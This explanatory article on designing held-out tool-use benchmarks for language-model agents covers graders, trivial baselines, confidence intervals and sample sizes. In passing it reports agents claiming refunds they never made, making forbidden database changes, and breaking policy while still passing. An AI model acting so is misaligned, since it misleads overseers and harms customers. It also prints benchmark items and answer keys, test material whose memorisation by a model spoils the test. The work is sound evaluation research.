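# Designing held-out evaluations of tool use by language models

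## What a tool-use evaluation measures

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up an order, change a database or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs for it. The model reads a description of each function. To use one, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with the function's name and arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

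A tool-use evaluation measures how often an agent succeeds at a set of tasks. Each task has a request, a starting state, a set of tools and a criterion for success. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its transcript is the full record. A grader, which may be a short program, another language model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded.

### One task from request to verdict

One task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is set in an online shop with an invented database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to be told both amounts.

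A second language model (GPT-4 in the original) plays Mei Davis, writing her side of the conversation from instructions the agent never sees. The instructions describe her as in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has a policy document with the shop's rules and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Each tool description gives the tool's name and the arguments it needs. For a return, the arguments are the order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method for the refund.

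One rule of the shop settles the matter. A delivered order allows a single return or a single exchange. A competent agent therefore looks up the order, works out that returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tells the customer both figures, and once she agrees makes this call:

```
return_delivered_order_items(
    payment_method_id="credit_card_1061405",
    item_ids=["2366567022"],
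    order_id="#W2890441")
```

The harness runs a Python function of that name, which sets the order's status to "return requested" and sends a line of text back to the agent. If the payment number had been missing from the customer's profile, that line would have been an error message. The agent then tells the customer that the return is under way, and the simulated customer ends the conversation.

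The grader is a few lines of code that compares the final database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies the two results. An agent that exchanges the furniture fails, as does one that returns the bottle but never mentions the smaller saving. The wording of the conversation and the number of lookups don't otherwise affect the score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could breach the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer first and still pass.

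The database matters because an agent can announce a refund it never made. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Kundu presents in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (2026), therefore grades the records an agent leaves in the backend and ignores what the agent writes about them.

### From single calls to work across many servers

Some tests grade only the model's function call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), by Shishir Patil and colleagues, is the best known of these. In an invented example, a user asks for the weather in Lyon over the next three days, and the model is given a description of a function, `get_forecast`, that takes a city (text) and a number of days (an integer). The correct call is `get_forecast(city="Lyon", days=3)`. A grader that compared characters would reject `get_forecast(days=3, city="Lyon")`, which means the same thing. BFCL's grader instead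 parses the call into a syntax tree, which represents the function, its arguments and their values. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method accepts reordered arguments and formatting differences but is strict about types, so `days="3"` fails because the value is text rather than an integer. In other items, none of the available functions fits the request, and the correct response is to call nothing.

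*LoopTool* (2025) counts 4,951 items in version 3 of BFCL, including 1,000 multi-turn conversations. After each turn, the grader compares the state of the backend with the expected state. Version 4 was in use by February 2026, when *RC-GRPO* (2026) reported results on it for models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The Mei Davis task belongs to a growing family of tests with a simulated user and a database. The original τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through part of the repair. Agents did markedly worse in this setup than when they worked without a user. The newest version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, corrects faulty tasks in the older domains and adds voice calls and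 a banking domain.

The bank is by far the hardest domain. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes its 97 tasks. The agent starts with 14 tools and a knowledge base of 698 documents. Another 51 tools appear only in those documents, so the agent can't use them unless it finds the right page. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel it. The average task takes between nine and ten tool calls, and the longest takes 33. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when models were given the necessary documents, the best score was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

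Scores have moved quickly since. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a table of independently run results, listed Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Each of the 97 tasks is worth just over one percentage point, so the three scores differ by less than one task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry marks τ²-bench, which covers the older domains, as saturated, meaning that the best systems have little room left to improve on it.

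A third kind of test gives the agent tools from many suppliers at once. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for offering tools to models. A program called a server lists its functions, and any harness that follows the protocol can use them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks over 36 real servers with 220 tools. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, of which it needs 2 to 8. The rest are distractors chosen to look plausible. The request never names a tool or a server.

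Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, shows a typical item on its leaderboard page. A user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls. They also ask for the date and locality of their company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate, among those begun between 2015 and 2023. The correct answer consists of five claims, one of which is that three campaigns tie. A judge model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and an agent passes if its average is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in a store of construction-company data, reported that there were none, and scored 0.4. GPT-5 queried the right database, put one campaign at the top of its answer, mentioned the other two in a note, and scored 1.0. An agent that got four claims right but left out the localities would score 0.8 and still pass.

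In October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led that leaderboard with 88.1%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Opus 5 at 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making the agent search for tools instead of giving it a list. There are 527 tools on 70 servers, and each search returns the five closest matches. The 95 tasks are everyday chores such as analysing a spreadsheet or finding a ticket. A judge model checks both the tool calls and the outcome against a list of key points. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 78.95% of the tasks, while most of the 12 models passed between 30% and 50%. Nearly half of all failures came from retrieving the wrong tools.

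"Success" means a well-formed call in one test, a correct database in another and a sufficiently complete answer in a third, so the scores of 88% on MCP-Atlas and 51% on the banking tasks are not directly comparable.

### What the score estimates

Someone who reads that an agent passes 80% of 50 airline tasks usually wants to know how it will do with the next customer. The 50 tasks are therefore a sample, and the reader is interested in the population of tasks they come from.

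Write p(t) for the probability that one run at task t succeeds. The quantity the reader wants is the average over the population:

θ = E[p(t)], for a task t drawn at random from the population.

The test contains a fixed list of n tasks, and the list has an average of its own:

L = [p(t₁) + p(t₂) + … + p(tₙ)] / n.

The published score is the share of runs that succeeded. It estimates L directly, but estimates θ only to the extent that the list resembles the population. Either average is called pass@1 when taken over single attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

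An invented example shows how much θ and L can differ. Suppose half of a shop's requests are simple and half are compound, and a model succeeds with probability 0.9 on simple requests and 0.5 on compound ones. Then θ is 0.70. If a test of 100 tasks happens to include 65 simple ones and 35 compound ones, L is 0.76. Running the same test a thousand times would estimate L very precisely, but it would not bring the estimate any closer to θ.

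Results on a fixed list of tasks are enough for some purposes. A team that wants to know whether a change broke anything can run the same list before and after it. But a claim that a model "can handle customer service" also covers tasks that aren't on the list, so anyone making it needs to explain what wider population of tasks the list represents.

Nobody draws the tasks in these evaluations at random from a register of real requests, so the way they are chosen also limits which requests a result applies to. Mo and colleagues started from 5,588 server configurations and dropped every server that required an access key; three students then proposed 300 tasks, and three others helped cut them to 95. Their result applies to tasks that an agent can do without logging in anywhere. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until only one outcome was possible, which makes grading reliable but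 excludes every request whose proper handling is open to argument. BFCL has one set of items from experts and another from users, which represent different populations.

The population also includes the conditions in which agents work. When Sierra moved its tasks to voice calls, the agents it tested passed 31–51% of them with clean audio, and 26–38% with background noise and callers who had accents and often interrupted.

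A tool-use evaluation always measures a model together with a harness. In April 2026 Scale AI replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, added retries for transient tool errors, and changed the judge model. Before these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.1%. Afterwards they scored 69.8% and 70.3%. Claude's eight-point lead disappeared, although the new judge and possibly different reasoning settings account for an unknown part of that.

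Scores also depend on smaller pieces of software, such as the parser BFCL needs to recognise tool calls in a model's raw output. If the parser misses an agent's correct calls, the agent will look incompetent. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) had to choose a parser for each model and could find no details of the Velvet models' format. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, which is why OpenRouter runs *τ²-Bench* to compare providers.

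However, a difference in scores between two harnesses may be due to chance rather than the software. GPT-5 scores 58.0% on the airline tasks in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, an independent implementation, and 62.5% on the official leaderboard. The two use different message limits and different numbers of tries (one versus four). But the standard error of the lower score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is 7.1 points, so chance alone could account for the 4.5-point gap.

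### Development sets and held-out sets

Building an agent involves looking at its failures. Suppose a developer reads a transcript in which the agent exchanged Mei Davis's furniture, then adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to calculate and quote both savings before any return or exchange. The task now passes. The new line might help thousands of other customers, or it might help only this one and confuse the rest. The developer can't find out which by rerunning the task, because they chose the line for its effect on that task.

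Evaluators therefore divide the tasks into two sets. Developers can examine the development set and learn from it as often as they like. The held-out set is used only to measure the system, not to build or tune it. If developers read held-out transcripts and then change the prompt, those tasks become development tasks. The score on them may keep rising, but it is no longer an estimate of θ.

The separation can fail through an agent's prompt. Princeton's agent leaderboard, on its page *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one agent's results because the file of worked examples in the agent's prompt contained tasks from the test set. Scale AI tries to prevent slower leaks by publishing only 500 of the MCP-Atlas tasks and keeping the other 500 private. Across its leaderboards, it also lists a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts.

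GPT-5.4 passed 75.4% of the tasks in the public half of MCP-Atlas and 70.6% of the whole set, which implies 65.8% on the private half. Bandi and colleagues found higher public scores for 19 of 20 models. They treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, since both exposure to the public tasks and an unlucky split could contribute to them.

A published score can differ from the success probability it estimates for several reasons. A small set of tasks may happen to be easy. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because the model and the simulated user both choose their words partly at random. If developers try many prompts, examples or runs and report the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. Contamination, in which test material reaches the model in training or through a web search during the test, can raise the score without improving the model's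 ability. Graders also pass some failed attempts and fail some successful ones. Adding tasks makes the score depend less on which tasks were chosen, but it doesn't fix contamination or grading errors.

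## Why a few inspected transcripts cannot rule out chance

Developers who have just connected a model to a set of tools often run it on about ten tasks and read the transcripts to decide whether the agent works. Reading transcripts is a good way to learn how an agent fails, but ten of them are consistent with a wide range of values for θ, the success rate over the whole population of tasks. On some tests, that range includes the success rate an agent with no ability would get by chance.

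### The range that ten runs leave open

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks drawn at random from the population, once each, and the grader makes no mistakes. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(10, k) · θᵏ · (1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of ten.

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval can be computed directly from this formula. Its lower end is the value of θ at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the value at which a result at least as bad would have that same probability.

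If the agent passes all ten tasks, the upper end of the interval is 100%, because no better result was possible. The lower end solves θ¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 69%. An agent that fails 30% of customers in the long run will still pass all ten tasks about once in 35 tries. Eight successes in ten give an interval from 44% to 97%, which covers both an agent that fails more often than it succeeds and one that is nearly ready for customers.

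The formula for a 95% confidence interval in most introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with so few runs. For eight successes in ten runs, it gives 55% to 105%. For ten successes in ten, it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the agent never fails.

More tasks raise the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate, but slowly. It is 83% after 20 successes in 20 tasks and 93% after 50 in 50. Telling two good agents apart takes many more tasks than showing that one of them is good.

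All these figures assume that nobody chose the tasks or transcripts with the outcome in mind. They also don't apply to ten runs of one task, which give evidence only about that task.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, made an early case for tool use by language models by printing transcripts in which an early version of GPT-4 used tools described in its prompt. In one of them, the model used a calendar and email to arrange a dinner with two other people. Random commands would practically never arrange a dinner, so a single genuine transcript shows that the model could do this at least once. But it gives very little information about how often the model would succeed. One success in one attempt gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate, and even that doesn't hold if the transcript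 was picked because it went well. Bubeck and colleagues described their approach as somewhat subjective and informal.

### What an agent can score by doing nothing

The dinner example is convincing because success by chance is so unlikely. The chance level of a test is the score an agent gets without the ability the test is supposed to measure. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, it is 25%. Some tests that require an agent to operate software also have a chance level well above zero, though people tend to assume it is zero.

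Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested two trivial agents on the original τ-bench. One did nothing and passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The other output all the data it had and passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Both did better on the airline tasks than GPT-4o, which read the policy, talked to the customers and passed about 35%.

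This happens because the grader checks only the final database and, for some tasks, required text in the agent's messages. Some airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task has no required text, an agent that never replies also passes. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 worked this way. The agent that output everything passed one more airline task and about four more retail tasks, because the required text in those tasks was a string from the database. Zhu and colleagues note that in some tasks the required text was as trivial as "4".

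Agents that try to help can score lower than the do-nothing agent, because any wrong change to the database fails the task. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared agents' actions on τ-bench with successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra mismatch in the number of database changes cut the odds of success by 96%, while each mismatch in the number of lookups cut them by 19%. The do-nothing agent never makes a wrong change, so it passes every task that requires only leaving the database unchanged.

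Princeton's leaderboard for the original airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, has 26 entries, and 13 of them score below the 38% that a silent agent would get. Some of these belong to models that did well elsewhere on the same list. o4-mini High passed 56% of tasks with a tool-calling harness and, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), 18% with a general-purpose one. The second agent may have completed some tasks that a silent agent can't and failed others that a silent agent passes, so its lower score doesn't show that it had less ability.

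The top score of 56% also combines both groups of tasks. An agent with that score passed 28 of the 50 tasks, but up to 19 of those could be tasks that an idle agent passes, so it may have passed as few as nine of the other 31. Reporting the two groups separately would show the actual number without further testing.

Repeating the runs doesn't expose the problem either. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any k. Since pass^k usually falls as k grows, the constant score makes the agent look perfectly reliable.

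### Five out of ten

Suppose somebody reads ten airline transcripts and finds five marked as successes. It would be natural to conclude that the agent has some grasp of the job. But if each task is an independent draw with a 38% chance of a pass, five or more passes in ten will occur 32% of the time. (Drawing ten different tasks from the actual 50 lowers this slightly, to 30%.)

| Passes in ten | 95% exact interval for the pass rate | Probability of at least this many at a 38% pass rate |
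|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% to 81% | 32% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | 13% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% | 4% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 0.006% |

Eight passes is the first result whose interval excludes 38%. Even then, the reader learns only that the agent beats one that does nothing, which is a low bar for an agent being considered for use with customers.

How much a count of passes means depends on the test's chance level. At the retail rate of 6%, chance would produce five or more passes in ten less than once in 6,000 tries, so five passes there would be strong evidence that the agent was doing something right.

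### Whether later versions closed the gap

Later versions of τ-bench still have the gap in the airline domain. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), τ²-bench and the March 2026 release both kept the database check and the required-text check for airline tasks. In retail, the March release added statements for a language model to check against the conversation, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have them. The telecom grader instead tests conditions in the environment, so an idle agent should fail any task where the customer starts with a fault and the grader checks that it is gone.

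τ²-bench still has many tasks that call for a refusal, which is partly why Im (2026) chose it for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. In a check on the 50 airline tasks, Im's standard agent averaged 0.36. Without a score for an agent that does nothing on the same release, we can't tell whether 0.36 is any better.

A later rule, in τ²-bench, denies credit to an agent that simply hangs, because the agent or the customer must end the conversation. An agent can satisfy this rule by immediately handing every customer to a human. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an accidental example of how much such a rule can matter. To train small controllers to choose an agent's next action, the researchers forced one action at a time and let each conversation run for a fixed number of turns. Most of the shortened conversations never ended, so they scored zero. Handing off was the only action that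 could score above zero, because it ended the conversation by itself. Over 6,771 decisions, the controllers never departed from a single fixed action. The researchers concluded that this pattern came from their cut-off and showed nothing about the controllers' judgement.

Correcting the answer key can even raise the score of an agent that does nothing. According to Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems in grading or specification. In one task, the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy as allowing a certificate only after a change or cancellation, which this customer didn't want. In their corrected version, the right solution is a single lookup that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes unless the grader also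 requires some text.

Sierra credits outside audits, especially a related one by Amazon, with many of the fixes in τ³-Bench. Cao (2026) found in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the new version had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, so the 38% figure applies to the 2024 tasks. Anyone using a newer release has to run the idle agent again, which takes almost no compute.

### Building baselines for a new test

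A baseline is the score of a deliberately simple agent on the same tasks with the same grader. The first such agent to build ends each task immediately, in whatever way the harness accepts. It passes every task whose correct outcome is "no change" or "no call", unless the grader also checks for an explanation. Language-model graders need this test too. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a web-browsing test, marked an empty reply correct on tasks whose answer was "N/A".

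For tests of single function calls, two more baselines show how much an agent could gain by guessing. One picks a tool at random, and the other always calls the tool that is most often correct. Suppose a test has 200 office requests and eight tools, and the grader checks only the name of the tool. Forty requests need no call, 60 need `search_calendar`, and the remaining 100 are spread over the other seven tools. An agent that does nothing scores 20%. One that picks among the eight tools at random scores 10%, because it gets one in eight of the 160 requests that need a call right. One that always calls `search_calendar` scores 30%. A model that scores 35% has therefore given very little evidence that it can choose among the eight tools, because it beats the best of these baselines by only five percentage points.

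If the grader also checks arguments, these baselines need a way to fill them in. A simple rule, such as copying the first date or order number in the request, gives a fairer comparison than random text. The most common tool and the copying rule should both be chosen using the development set. If they are chosen using the held-out tasks, the baseline is tuned to those tasks and its score will be too high.

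A model is very unlikely to guess the right tools when a task needs several from a large set. There are 15 ways to choose two tools out of six, but 38.6 million ways to choose eight out of 37, even before counting possible arguments. Random choice is therefore unlikely to inflate scores much on tests such as MCP-Atlas.

Evaluation designers also have to account for answers that need no tools. An agent asked for the abstract of a published paper may remember the paper from training. As a baseline, designers can give the same model the same requests with the tools removed. If it passes 30% of them without tools and 70% with tools, only the difference is evidence about tool use. The baseline also shows which tasks to replace, namely those the model passes without tools.

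A fifth baseline, modeled on the data-dumping agent in τ-bench, outputs everything the tools return. It matters when the grader searches for a string or checks that an answer contains certain claims, because such graders often don't check the rest of the reply.

Low baselines are achievable. An agent that does nothing scores 0% on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, according to an example report by Zhu and colleagues. Under their checklist, every benchmark should have a published figure of this kind, but OSWorld and KernelBench, two of the benchmarks they assessed, had none.

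Test designers can also choose tasks that lower the score a trivial agent gets. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in which the agent should act with tasks in which it should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts gets 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, and one that always refuses gets the reverse. For tasks that change something, the grader checks the tool calls and has a judge read the final reply, so silence shouldn't count as a refusal. If there are equal numbers of each kind, both trivial agents would still average 50% over all tasks. Both would score zero if a pair counted as passed only when the agent got both tasks right.

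### Failures outside the sample and successes by a wrong route

Someone who reads only ten transcripts will usually miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 5% of conversations, ten random transcripts contain no example of it 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a reader needs 59 transcripts, or 299 if the failure occurs in 1% of conversations.

Im measured how often agents made changes to the database in tasks where the correct action list contained none, which is a serious failure of this kind. Without added safeguards, agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini made such changes in 58 of 300 airline conversations and 2 of 240 retail conversations. At those rates, a random sample of ten transcripts would include no such failure 12% of the time for airline and 92% of the time for retail. A reader would need about 360 retail transcripts to be 95% sure of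 seeing at least one. These are older models, and better models fail less often, so finding their failures would take even more transcripts.

A transcript marked as a success can also contain a failure that is easy to miss. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives an example from the database tasks in AgentBench, a collection of agent tests. If a request leaves out a record's identifier, an agent that guesses it correctly gets the same score as one that looked it up. A reader won't notice the guess without tracing where each argument came from. With another customer, the same habit would lead the agent to change the wrong record.

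Estimates of how common such successes are vary widely with the definition. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of τ²-bench's airline domain, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state could be correct. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Cao, Driouich and Thomas found improper procedure behind 27% to 78% of reported successes. The two ranges don't contradict each other, because the first study counts calls and the second counts whole tasks. Even the lower range is high enough to matter to someone inspecting ten transcripts.

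Careful reading catches some of these cases, but less reliably than one might expect. In Im's study, two people labelled 120 conversations using the policy, the full transcripts and the database changes. They agreed in 65% of cases on whether the agent had followed the policy, and in 74% after a meeting to align their criteria. Much of that agreement would have arisen by chance, because both usually answered "yes". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31.

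Language models were no better at reading transcripts. A GPT-4.1-mini judge with full transcripts passed 10 of 11 conversations in which the annotators had confirmed a forbidden change. When Im added the policy document, the judge passed all 11. Always answering "compliant" would match the final human labels in an estimated 69% of conversations, and none of the four automatic graders in Im's main comparison did better on policy compliance.

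## How many tasks are needed

The number of tasks needed depends on how precisely the test should estimate θ, or on how small a difference between two systems it should detect. Fifty tasks can be enough to show that one agent is far better than another, but reliably detecting a five-point improvement can take more than a thousand. More are needed when many tasks depend on the same tools, because each task then adds less information.

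### The standard error of a success rate

Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. For a task drawn at random and attempted once, the average score is θ. The score lies 1 − θ above that average with probability θ, and θ below it with probability 1 − θ. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ).

Over n independent tasks the variances add up to nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the total score by n to get a success rate divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

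SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

In practice, the observed success rate stands in for θ. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Success rate | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A 95% confidence interval for a pass rate extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and halving its width takes four times as many tasks. For an agent that passes 60% of its tasks, the interval is ±13.6 percentage points with 50 tasks, ±6.8 with 200 and ±3.0 with 1,000.

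*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks with a library of 1,665 tools to search. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 52.2% and GPT-5.4 passed 51.9%. The intervals around these scores extend 5.3 and 5.4 points to each side, so the gap of 0.3 points is too small to show which model is better at such tasks.

### Miller's framework

The formula above treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made this assumption explicit for language models, with θ as the quantity to estimate. Benchmark tables rarely had error bars at the time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for ICLR 2026, still describes their adoption as uneven.

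Miller splits the score on each task into the model's average score on that task, which is p(t) in the notation used here, and a random part that changes from run to run. The variance splits in the same way:

θ(1 − θ) = Var[p(t)] + E[p(t)(1 − p(t))].

The term Var[p(t)] comes from the choice of tasks, and the other from luck within a run. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Repeating the runs reduces only the luck term. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) accordingly counts runs instead of tasks, and its power analysis gives nine runs per agent to detect a 2% improvement. With 200 tasks from this even spread, the standard error is 3.5 points for one run per task, and repeating the runs cannot reduce it below 2.0 points.

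For a team that cares only about its fixed list of tasks, Var[p(t)] does not contribute to the standard error, which is 2.9 points in the same example.

When a grader gives partial credit, Miller computes the variance from the observed scores, because the pass-or-fail formula overstates it. Meta used the pass-or-fail formula for such scores in its Llama 3 report, which made some of the confidence intervals too wide.

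### When the textbook interval is too narrow

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

They tested this by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generating 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate (its coverage). The textbook 95% interval had a coverage of only 92.5% at 100 tasks, and it did worse with fewer tasks.

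The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. It redraws the observed tasks with replacement thousands of times and measures how much the average moves, so it can't produce outcomes that the sample lacks. In PlanBench-XL, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B passed none of the 327 tasks, and Liu and colleagues report bootstrap intervals of zero width for both. An exact interval runs from 0% to 1.1%. The two zero-width intervals also lower the reported average half-width across the ten models to 2.94 points, while the models scoring between 50% and 65% have half-widths above five points.

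Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single success rate. One is the Wilson interval. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. After S successes in n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Both intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size in the simulation. The exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be, but it is the best choice for ten tasks if guaranteed coverage matters most.

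One of their real examples is a tool-use test from LangChain with 20 tasks, in which agents spell out strings using 26 tools that each type one letter. On a test of that size, the methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 19 of 20 passed | 20 of 20 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 76% to 99% | 84% to 99.9% |
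| Exact | 75% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |

The textbook interval's coverage depends on the success rate as well as the number of tasks. If an agent's true rate is 60%, the binomial formula gives a coverage of 94.8% at 100 tasks, which is close enough to 95% for practical purposes. If the true rate is 95%, the coverage is 88% at 100 tasks and only 93% at 200. Miller's simple formula is adequate for a mid-range score on a few hundred tasks. For an agent good enough to deploy, the Wilson interval is safer and takes one extra line of code.

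Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with groups of related questions and comparisons of two models on the same questions. When these were small, only Bayesian methods reached the intended coverage. In comparisons where the two models' results were independent, an interval based on Fisher's exact test also reached it, but was wider than necessary. The simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the data came from the distributions those methods assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, though their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the textbook intervals.

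### The size of difference a test can detect

Most evaluations compare two systems, such as an old prompt and a new one. Suppose each system attempts its own random sample of n tasks, and their true success rates are θ₁ and θ₂. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √([θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)]/n).

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when the systems are equally good. Statistical power is the chance of reaching that threshold when there is a real difference. For a power of 80%, the real difference δ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

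n = 2.8² · [θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)]/δ².

Detecting a 20-point gain over a success rate of 60% takes about 78 tasks per system. A 10-point gain takes 353, and a 5-point gain takes 1,466. Variance is smaller near the top of the scale, but so are the gaps that people care about. The two leading models on MCP-Atlas differ by about one point at 88%, and detecting a real gap of that size would take about 16,000 tasks per system.

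These numbers seem to conflict with practitioners' advice. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, recommends that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, rather than delay because they think they need hundreds. It explains that changes made early in development often have large effects, and adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder tests.

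A small set of tasks can be enough if the effects are large. From a 60% baseline, a comparison with 50 tasks per system has 80% power to detect a gain of about 24 percentage points. With 20 tasks per system, the gain has to be about 34 points. A new tool description that lets an agent use a database for the first time could easily have an effect that large, but most later changes to a prompt will have smaller ones.

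Suppose a team keeps its 50 tasks and makes a change that raises the true success rate from 60% to 65%. If it tests the old and new agents on separate samples, the difference has about an 8% chance of being statistically significant. The observed gain would have to reach about 19 points to be significant, so a team that reported only its significant results would overstate this improvement almost fourfold. More than a quarter of the time, the improved agent would score lower than the old one, and the team might discard the change.

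A small set of tasks drawn from failures is still useful for finding out what to fix. But these tasks are harder for the current agent than a random sample would be, so the score on them is not an estimate of θ.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Running both systems on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise without requiring more tasks. If a task is hard for both, subtracting one system's score from the other's cancels out that difficulty.

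Take an invented example with 200 tasks, each attempted once by systems A and B:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 108 | 24 |
| A fails | 12 | 56 |

A passes 132 tasks (66%) and B passes 120 (60%), so the difference is 6 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, its standard error would be 4.8 points and the result would be unremarkable. The paired calculation uses the difference on each task, which is 1 on the 24 tasks that only A passes, −1 on the 12 that only B passes, and 0 on the other 164. Its standard error is

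SE = √(24 + 12 − (24 − 12)²/200)/200 = 0.030,

or 3.0 points. The difference is now about two standard errors, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.043. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good.)

McNemar's exact test, however, shows no significant difference between A and B at the usual 5% level. If A and B were equally good, each of the 36 tasks on which they disagree would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would be 0.065.

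Both calculations are valid. With 36 disagreements, only certain p-values are possible. A split of 25 to 11 would give 0.029, and no split gives a value between that and 0.065. The exact test therefore has a false-positive rate of 2.9% here, which is stricter than necessary. The normal approximation is less strict but doesn't guarantee a limit on that rate. A team should choose its test before seeing the p-values, since otherwise it can pick the one that supports the conclusion it prefers. It should also report the interval, which runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points by the normal approximation, to show how much uncertainty remains.

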